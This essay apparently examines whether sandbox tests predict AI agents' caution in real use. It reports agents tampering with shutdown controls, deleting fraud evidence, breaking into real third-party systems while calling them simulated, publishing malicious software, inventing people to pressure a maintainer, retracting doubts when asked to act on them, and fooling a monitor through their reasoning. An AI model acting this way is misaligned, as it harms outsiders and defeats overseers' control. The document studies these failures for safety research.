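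Unsanctioned behavior was so rare that the researchers' first scenarios typically produced none, and they had to rewrite them to get something to measure. Rewriting scenarios until a model misbehaves can create a false result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whether or not anyone threatens to replace it. If a researcher writes 20 versions of a threatening scenario and runs each 20 times, there is about a 79% chance that at least one version produces misbehavior in three or more runs (at least 15%). If the researcher then removes the threat from that version and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back toward 5%, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their rewrites on random combinations of features and models.

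*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used ordinary, low-stakes office and server tasks, partly so that agents would be less likely to suspect a test. Several tasks tested whether agents were willing to stop. In one, the agent was supposed to pause a software rollout when maintenance began. In another, it had to save its work before a cost limit shut down the machine, but it could also tamper with the shutdown controls. Across ten models, agents took an improper shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases.

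Blocking the approved way to finish a task increased the rate of shortcuts the most, by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. Agents that could finish properly usually did, much as a pilot may follow every rule until weather closes the planned airport. A sandbox in which every task has a permitted solution would miss most of this behavior, whether or not the model recognized the test.

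### Carelessness and deliberate wrongdoing

Most of these experiments measure whether a model will take an action despite evidence that the action is wrong. Rivasseau's own experiment is an extreme example. The chief executive of a fictional bank ordered an agent monitoring its messages to delete evidence of fraud and an injured employee's call for help. Twelve of the 16 models deleted messages in at least some runs. In 85 of the 160 runs, the model explicitly described the fraud or violence in its reasoning and then deleted the evidence.

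A careless agent might delete the same messages because it never read them. Preventing carelessness takes different precautions, such as listing what a command will erase, making a backup, and asking when an instruction is unclear. A model could refuse every criminal order and still neglect all these precautions, so blackmail rates are a poor guide to how an agent will treat a customer's files.

Of the studies that compare runs in which a model suspected a test with other runs, *SayDo* comes closest to measuring carelessness, because it counts unsafe actions in hazardous physical tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models differed in the same direction. But the most obviously dangerous tasks might both arouse suspicion and make the model hold back. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference,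 its effect on the test's overall result could be modest. If a model suspected a test in a fifth of its episodes, the test would show 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36% unsafe episodes, instead of the 39% it would show without suspicion.

Developers now report careless-looking behavior in system cards, but they don't always separate it from knowing violations. According to the third-party notes *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic uses "reckless" for ignoring safety limits that are stated or obvious from common sense. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Internal signals indicated that the model knew it was overstepping, so at least some of these actions were not oversights. *Section 4b*, another set of notes, describes steering experiments on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which destructive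 actions became less common when signals for caution and perfectionism were strengthened and more common when positive emotions were. Such experiments could show what makes an agent check before it acts, but these did not vary whether the model thought the situation was real.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, look better. OpenAI built a test after one of that year's intrusions by AI models into real systems, and gave the models difficult or impossible tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. In realistic workplace tests, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to lose data or make unauthorized transactions.

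These tests cover behavior relevant to caution, but Astra often suspects it is being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. In a statement quoted by Transformer, Apollo said that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. In simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often attacked targets it did not have permission to attack, even when it was unsure whether they were real.

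A direct test of carelessness would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask an agent to free up space on a server, vary only the realism cues, and count how often it inspects a folder or makes a backup before deleting anything. None of the experiments above makes that comparison.

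## AI agents that treated real systems as part of an exercise

Models that suspected a test in the experiments on evaluation awareness were right, because the settings were staged. In 2026, AI developers discovered that their agents had broken into the computers of real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Some of the agents had described those computers as part of the exercise, which is the opposite of the mistake made by the officer in Hawaii, who apparently took a drill for a real attack.

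Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. All happened in "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model reads a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. The prompts didn't limit where the models could look for the flag, and the models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

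Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its records after OpenAI reported a similar break-in on July 21. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

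### What the agents did

| Model | Situation in the test | Effect on outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Made its own target unreachable | Entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information | Used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Could not get the flag from its target | Took user data from a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | Lost access |
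| Claude Mythos 5 | Had a plan that required a public software registry | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed; entered a security company's database | Ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule | Entered an unrelated company's system | Stopped after recognizing a real company |

Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The registry removed the software within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to check it. Even in its first report, Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realized by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

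The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up as soon as it had broken its target, but the command for ending the task didn't work, even after seven more tries. This fault in the test kept the model from stopping, which was the cautious choice. It could still have waited for its budget to run out, but it went looking for other machines instead.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' values. (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The company had told the models that they were offline, so the models concluded, "arguably reasonably", that whatever they could reach was simulated. Testers often add realistic details to such exercises, so realism alone doesn't prove that a target is real. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the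 newest of the three in that report, had stopped without prompting.

One detail already didn't fit this account well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026, which was the correct year.

At the end of August, Anthropic described two failures in the models themselves in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), though it still partly blamed the set-up. In its full assessment on September 9, Anthropic named these failures biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even though this could cause harm. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

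New experiments caused the change. Investigators paused the recorded runs at many points and questioned the model. They showed its evidence to fresh copies of the same model. They also edited the record, restarted runs from a chosen point, and counted how often the model made the same choice. In longer replays, another AI model supplied the responses, so the agents did not touch any outside systems.

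### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

When copies of Mythos 5 judged each result from the original run separately, they said 79% came from real systems rather than simulated ones. During the run itself, the model clearly labeled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% of its actions and ignored the question of whether it was real in 27%.

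Part of this gap may come from the method, since the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. They also lacked the original context, including the statement that there was no internet access. A strong initial belief can justify discounting only so much contrary evidence. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that everything is simulated, and each new observation is twice as likely on the real internet. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, and seven independent observations of this kind would shift the odds to 99 to 128, making the real internet the more likely explanation.

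The model would be making a very unlikely assumption if it avoided this calculation by supposing that it was in a perfect copy of the internet. Someone would have had to copy payment companies, email providers and security firms for a single exercise. No observation could count against the assumption, though, because a perfect copy would look exactly like the real internet.

When questioned, the model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as signs that the internet was real accumulated. About 88% of its answers acknowledged this shortly after it committed to publishing the software. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software. It rose to about 40% after the system condensed the record of earlier work for the second time, which suggests that the model's own earlier reasoning influenced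 its answers more than the outside evidence did.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the investigators described the question as a private note, doing so in 27% of those answers compared with 13% of ordinary ones. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to between 1% and 2% when asked why it was going ahead.

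Even the lower figure reflects very badly on Mythos 5's caution. A police trainer who thinks there is a 2% chance that a gun is loaded doesn't let anyone pull the trigger. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

### What the model said and what it did

Investigators next added realism cues to the record, such as genuine-looking security certificates. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, these cues raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without them. Cues that suggested a simulation didn't change its actions much either.

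A plain statement worked better. In replays where the record included a statement that the address belonged to a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original way of publishing the software, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to achieve the same result. In real operations, an agent rarely has such a clear statement that a system is real.

The investigators also tried a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. How well it worked depended on how recently the model had read it.

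| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity outweigh an instruction. It saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. The replays began mid-attack, so they don't show how long a limit would hold if the model had read it at the start. In July the company thought clear limits in the original prompts would probably have kept the models off the internet.

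Anthropic has since asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a false claim gives the model a reason to treat anything it reaches as fake, while an instruction applies whether or not the internet is real.

### A model that checked and a model that didn't

The internal research model considered whether the internet was real more carefully than Mythos 5 did. After losing its target, it ran tests and reasoned at length, but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from this period as showing that the internet was real, whereas Anthropic found that a separate copy interpreted 66% of it that way. In replays of the same period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. When investigators accused it of bias, it conceded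 at least part of the charge every time, which Mythos 5 seldom did.

The replays also weakened the hopeful interpretation from July of how the run ended. When the model was restarted at the point where it had recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further block of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions depended heavily on one another, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

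The research model always backed off when investigators wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, and never did when a fictional name replaced the company's real one. In every replay where it had a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it quit within four turns of losing its target. Similarly, agents doing the low-stakes office tasks in *Instrumental Choices* took improper shortcuts mostly when they had no approved way to finish.

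Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that the company was real in 89% of its answers, but in 75% it also said that it had permission. It inferred that the company had an arrangement with the organizers because the company's site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. The table shows what happened when investigators added information to the record.

| Information added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's site |
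|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 67% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23%, almost always only reading |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real did not, because the model already accepted that it was. Opus 4.7 raised the question of permission by itself in only 1.5% of replays. When investigators asked who had authorized the attack, it answered every time that nobody had. The model could work out that it lacked permission but didn't check before acting, so its failure is closer to carelessness than to a wrong belief about being in a test.

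### Agents with permission to use the internet

Anthropic's July explanation relied on the models having been told that they were offline. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge run 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were involved.

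In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but thought harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided.

The institute's set-up also had faults. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so a false statement about internet access can't be the whole cause. An agent in a partly simulated exercise may still be unsure whether the people it meets online are part of the exercise.

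*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information would make Mythos 5 stop its attack. The researchers restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25.

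This result is worse than Anthropic's, in which one plain line always blocked the original plan. The incidents and the position of the information both differed. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while the institute put its statements in a summary that the model read before up to 50 further turns. If recent text influences the model most, as with the reminders about scope, the model could have returned to its plan.

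The institute also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all favoring the answer "simulated". In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, though many real projects use one too.

### Incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Nobody had given OpenAI's agents internet access, on purpose or by accident. According to Anthropic, they escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered another outside system because that system held information about the benchmark the agent was trying to solve. A mistaken belief about their surroundings explains less of the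 agents' behavior in this case, since it is hard to escape a sealed environment by accident.

Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents at Meta and Google. Meta reported a problem in an outside company's test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and at Google, a model gained unauthorized access to three outside systems. Attacks on real targets are therefore not unique to models trained by one developer.

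### Rebuilding the incidents in a simulation

A few incidents can't show how often a model behaves this way, so Anthropic and the institute both built simulated versions. In Anthropic's main scenario, the only solution was outside the permitted scope. The company counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The institute wrote 100 scenarios and counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

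| Model | Anthropic: severe harm | AISI: attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did much the worst of the three models in both simulations. Results for the newer models differ widely between the two, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and had another AI model actively try to provoke the models being tested. Newer models also aren't always safer. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, caused severe harm in only 22% of Anthropic's simulated runs, less often than the newer Opus 5.

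A deeper problem with these rates is that in every harmful run of Anthropic's scenario, the model described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the rest it accepted the computers as real but took the people for bots or actors. It was right that nobody could get hurt in this scenario, since an AI model had written the messages from the supposed humans, and a capable agent might notice that.

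A run like this could mean that the model is reckless, or that it correctly saw that nothing was at stake. The results would look the same either way, but only a reckless model would be dangerous in live work. Anthropic's figures therefore don't show whether Opus 5 would harm real people in 31% of such situations or in almost none. The replays with edited records share some of this weakness, since their "real" internet was also staged.

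The newer Claude models may also have done better because they suspected their conduct was being tested. In the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, and the newer models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that investigators linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 35% of audits of Claude Mythos 5.1 and 43% of audits of the later Mythos 5.2. cheema criticizes Anthropic for hardly estimating how this awareness changes the model's behavior.

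The institute's original runs took place on the real internet, so they offer a rough check on the simulation. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 original runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). In the simulated scenarios, their rates of attempted delivery were 60% and 7%. Mythos 5 had the higher rate in both settings, but both models had higher rates in simulation. Each simulated run began after a history of failed attempts, which may have pushed the models toward drastic measures. GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions in only one original run, which is too few to establish a ratio.

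### Mistaken belief or convenient belief

An agent that attacks a real system while calling it simulated may simply be mistaken, and would stop if it knew the truth. Or it may hold on to the belief because it lets the agent finish the task. Even then, the agent need not be lying. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and tools that read its internal activity gave only weak hints of unspoken doubt.

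If an agent is simply mistaken in believing that a real system is part of an exercise, better evidence should change both what it says and what it does, and its answers should not depend on who is listening. An agent that believes this because it is convenient should change its words more than its actions, and find a new justification when an old one fails. Mythos 5 fits the convenient case better, because it admitted more in private and withdrew its doubts when someone asked it to act on them.

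Mistaken belief that the systems were simulated still explains part of the models' behavior. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations or have no contact with the real world, so a model may learn to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. A pilot who had spent almost their whole career in simulators might do the same. That habit would also make the model's bad arguments all favor the same conclusion, as the institute found, even if the model had no desire to finish the task. The research model's behavior fits a mixture of mistaken belief and a desire to finish the task, because it stopped when it accepted that a company was real but was slow to accept it.

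Another possibility is that an agent mostly continues whatever it has been doing. Its statements about what is real may then have little influence on its actions, and asking what it "really" believed may be the wrong question. The fading reminders fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the idea that the agent believed what was convenient.

An experiment could separate these causes by keeping the evidence the same and changing which answer lets the agent finish its task. In half of the runs, the agent could finish only if an ambiguous server were a practice machine, and in the other half only if it were a real one. An agent that habitually assumes it is in a simulation would give the same answer in both halves, while one that believes whatever is convenient would change its answer. Neither Anthropic nor the institute reported such a comparison.

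Independent findings could also help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in September to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR and Redwood Research published a short investigation of the OpenAI incident in August. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on the Anthropic or AISI incidents.

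The explanation affects which precautions will work. Accurate prompts and clearly labeled systems would correct a mistaken belief but would do less against one the agent held because it was convenient. A convenient belief can also mislead a supervisor. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the record included the agent's reasoning, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat them as allowed. It flagged about 50% when the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the messages, the actions and their results.

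## What a sandbox result can say about an AI agent's caution in use

In Anthropic's simulated cyberattack, Claude Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in 33% of runs, and in every harmful run it described the situation as fake in some way. To predict the rate of severe harm in real use, a tester needs to know how often the model believes its situation is fake, both in the simulation and in real use, and how much that belief changes its behavior.

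### The arithmetic of a mixed result

Let *q* be the share of sandbox runs in which the model treats its situation as fake. Let *F* be its rate of reckless behavior in those runs, and *A* its rate in the runs it treats as real. The sandbox then shows an overall rate of

*qF* + (1 − *q*)*A*

The same formula gives the rate in use if we replace *q* with *u*, the share of real situations that the model wrongly treats as fake. The table applies the formula to two invented agents. The relaxed agent is reckless only when it thinks the situation is fake, while the guarded agent behaves well when it suspects a test.

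| | *q* | *F* | *A* | Sandbox rate | *u* | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed agent | 0.6 | 55% | 0% | 33% | 0.02 | 1.1% |
| Guarded agent | 0.9 | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 0.05 | 9.6% |

The sandbox lacks even relative validity here, because a company that chose between the agents by their sandbox rates would pick the guarded one and get almost nine times as much reckless behavior in use.

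The sandbox rate minus the rate in use is (*q* − *u*)(*F* − *A*). The sandbox rate is therefore 32 percentage points too high for the relaxed agent and about 8 too low for the guarded one. This error disappears if the model believes its situation is fake equally often in both settings, or if it behaves the same way whatever it believes.

Extra sandbox runs help less than they seem to, because only one in ten shows how the guarded agent acts when it thinks the stakes are real. To be 95% confident that *A* is below 10%, a tester needs 29 such runs without a reckless act, or about 290 runs in all. If the model recognizes every run as a test, no number of runs is enough. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a toy simulation of this case, with one system that was always safe and another that was safe only when a cue was present. Over 100,000 test episodes each, all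 with the cue present, they failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time, respectively. Their failure rates diverged sharply once the cue was sometimes missing.

Hidden mixtures also cause errors in ordinary product testing. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines a statistical rule for approving AI systems from offline tests. Wrong approvals rose to 9.6%, still within the promised limit, when the simulated data broke one of the rule's assumptions. They rose to 26% when the data contained a hidden mixture of two groups, and checks that compared visible groups could miss the problem.

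### Estimating how often a model thinks its situation is fake

Testers usually estimate *q* from what the model writes, so they miss any suspicion it leaves unstated. Suppose the guarded agent suspected a test in 90% of runs but said so in only 10%. The tester would assume the agent took the other 90% for real, see a reckless rate of 2% in those runs, and forecast about 2% in use, when the true figure would be 9.6%. Outsiders often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, which can leave out suspicion that the full reasoning states. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning showed more signs of test awareness than the summaries did.

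A developer can at least compare how often an agent voices suspicion in tests and in real use. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam voiced suspicion about as often in its developers' test data as it normally did in deployment, except in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. If real users make the same odd requests as the testers, those requests will arouse suspicion in use too, and the test remains a fair sample. A fake-looking file system, however, arouses suspicion that would not occur in use, which makes the test a worse predictor of the agent's caution there.

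*F* can also be an average of different behaviors. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B refused 80% of harmful requests when it thought the user was testing its boundaries, 43% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 35% when it mentioned no test. Two sandboxes could therefore make a model suspect a test equally often and still give different results, because the model suspects a different kind of test in each.

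### When the stated belief is an excuse

The forecasts for the two invented agents assume that *F* and *A* are the same in use as in the sandbox, so that only the share of situations treated as fake changes. That is reasonable if an agent's belief about whether a situation is fake causes its behavior, as it sometimes does. In *Value Leakage*, telling models in the prompt that they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias that their own values introduced into their answers.

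If the belief is an excuse, the assumption fails. The relaxed agent might decide to break the rules in 33% of hard tasks, whatever its surroundings, and then call them fake. It might call the situation fake in another 27% of tasks without doing any harm. The sandbox would again show *q* = 0.6, *F* = 55% and *A* = 0. But on equally hard tasks in use, the agent would be reckless 33% of the time rather than 1.1%, because it would make the excuse whenever it needed one. The same sandbox data therefore support two forecasts that differ by a factor of 30. In Anthropic's replays of the real break-ins, Mythos 5 changed its statements much more readily than its actions, which fits the worse forecast.

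How often an agent misbehaves in use also depends on how often real work presents it with an impossible task or unclear permission, which Anthropic does not know. If one real task in 100 were like that, and the agent behaved well in the rest, even the 33% rate would amount to 0.33% of all tasks.

### What an agent has in place of fear, licenses and examiners

Evidence about professionals could help fill this gap if agents were careful or careless for similar reasons. Some of the human reasons apply to agents better than others.

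An AI agent has no body, so fear of injury has no obvious counterpart. The nearest equivalent is a tendency to avoid being retrained or replaced. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek a grader's approval to avoid modification, and in the blackmail scenarios some models acted against a company that planned to replace them. That tendency would not make an agent more careful with other people's files. Fear may account for part of the combat factor of 7 to 10, so there is no reason to expect a gap that large in agents.

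AI models do seem to have a working equivalent of care for others, whether or not they feel anything. Developers train models to avoid harming people, and Anthropic's internal research model always backed off when investigators wrote into its reasoning that the company it was attacking was real. In the formula, this restraint means a low *A*. It would make an agent safer in use than in a sandbox, much as Milgram's participants stopped sooner if they believed the shocks were real. But the restraint can be weak. Mythos 5 kept attacking a software maintainer despite 16 statements that he was a real person.

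A pilot knows while she is flying that she can lose her license for flying dangerously. An AI agent that deletes a customer's data usually faces nothing comparable during the task. Its developer may retrain or withdraw it later, which changes future behavior but does little to deter the agent at the time. Any lawsuit or customer complaint also falls on the developer rather than the agent.

Of the pressures on people in simulators, grading has the closest counterpart in AI agents, because reinforcement learning consists of grading. Højmark and colleagues studied two versions of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal such reasoning and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In another model, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage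 points. But a cockpit examiner generally rewards caution, while a grader of coding tasks may reward only a finished program. A model that assumes it is always being graded could therefore be careful in safety tests and reckless in ordinary work.

Human surprise involves a racing heart and a forgotten procedure, and nobody has shown anything similar in an agent. But an agent can meet a situation unlike any in its training. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Pilots who met an unexpected stall had trouble carrying out the recovery they knew, whereas the problem with the agents was what they planned to do, since they carried out even complicated plans competently.

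Habit may be even stronger in agents than in people, since training is the only practice they get. Anthropic reports that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model called reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior acceptable because its surroundings were simulated. Many of these cases came from faulty computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The behavior became rarer during training, so training did not clearly reward it. A small amount of bad practice can still matter, as it may have for the first officer of Flight 587, who took the misleading simulator course only four times.

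### How far the comparison with people holds

The case for applying the human evidence to AI agents rests mostly on grading and habit. Those two were enough to produce large differences among people doing ordinary work in no danger, such as hospital staff cleaning their hands. An agent that has learned that some situations are graded and others aren't could show the same pattern, even without fear, a career or a conscience.

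However, pilots nearly always know whether they are in a simulator or an aircraft. For them, *q* is close to 1 in the simulator and *u* is close to 0 in the aircraft, so a paired comparison measures *F* and *A* directly. An agent has to guess which setting it is in, so its result mixes *F* and *A* in unknown proportions. Pilots also build most of their habits in real aircraft, whereas many of an agent's training environments are simulated. Finally, pilots vary, so one pilot's bad habit rarely spreads to a whole airline, but every copy of a model has the same habits.

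These differences seem to rule out using any percentage from a cockpit or a hospital ward to correct an agent's sandbox score. The methods carry over better, especially measuring the same behavior in the test and at work and comparing the two. Developers can improve on what airlines do by putting a new model into situations that real users have already created.

### Replaying real conversations before a release

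OpenAI has tried this on a large scale, using a method it announced in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior. Another AI model then counts the known kinds, and the resulting rates serve as forecasts. After the release, the researchers count misbehavior in real traffic the same way and compare the rates with the forecasts.

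The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They all came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, not from business accounts or coding agents. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including sexual content and lying about a tool's results.

The method's main advantage is that it brings *q* close to *u*, so the tester has less need to know *F* and *A*. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort transcripts, labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests.

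The simulation correctly predicted the direction of most large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 (92%), while OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in seven (54%). Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the existing tests 16 times.

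Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts. This makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this rough order right will have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88. Predicting that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2 gives 0.87.

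| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting facts it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

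The last row contains the largest error. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, while a forecast of no change would have missed by a factor of only about three. Over all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation did no better than assuming no change. It was closer for 11 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the simulation did better for eight of those. However, a developer cannot know before the release which kinds will change that much.

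Williams and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they improved the simulation after the model's release. They attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for chat, where the environment is fairly simple.

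### From one reply to a long task

An agent's caution matters most in long tasks, and a single reply is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in them. The older model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so the new model never has to deal with a situation it created itself. Anthropic's agents got into trouble in such situations, for example after one had made its own target unreachable.

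Small risks also add up over a long run. If an agent took a reckless action once in every 10,000 actions, and its actions were independent, about one in six runs of 1,800 actions would include a reckless one. Mythos 5's run was roughly that long. Actions are not independent, though. A reminder about permitted targets had much less effect on Mythos 5 after a few turns, so a rate measured on single replies could be far too low for the later part of a task.

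An agent may also cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked around a security check through steps that could each look acceptable on their own. Earlier models had usually stopped at such barriers. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), 20 AI researchers probed agents for two weeks in a live laboratory. The paper focuses on failures that arise when a language model is combined with memory, communication channels and delegated authority. Replaying a chat reply cannot fully test any of these.

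The 20 categories provide little evidence about caution. Most concern offensive content or honesty, and none covers deleting files without a backup or exceeding permissions. In the category closest to caution, needless requests for confirmation count as a fault, so an improvement there could mean that a model checks less often before acting.

Williams and colleagues extended the method to coding agents, using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm they wanted to forecast, so a second model imitated the tools. It had access to the original code and to records of past tool results, which made the imitation hard to spot. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would be a perfect imitation. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at close to the same rates in simulation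 as in real use. But this check covered a model already in use, working on tasks from one company's staff, so it is weaker evidence of how well the method forecasts a new model's behavior with outside users.

Rare disasters remain out of reach. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### More realistic tests

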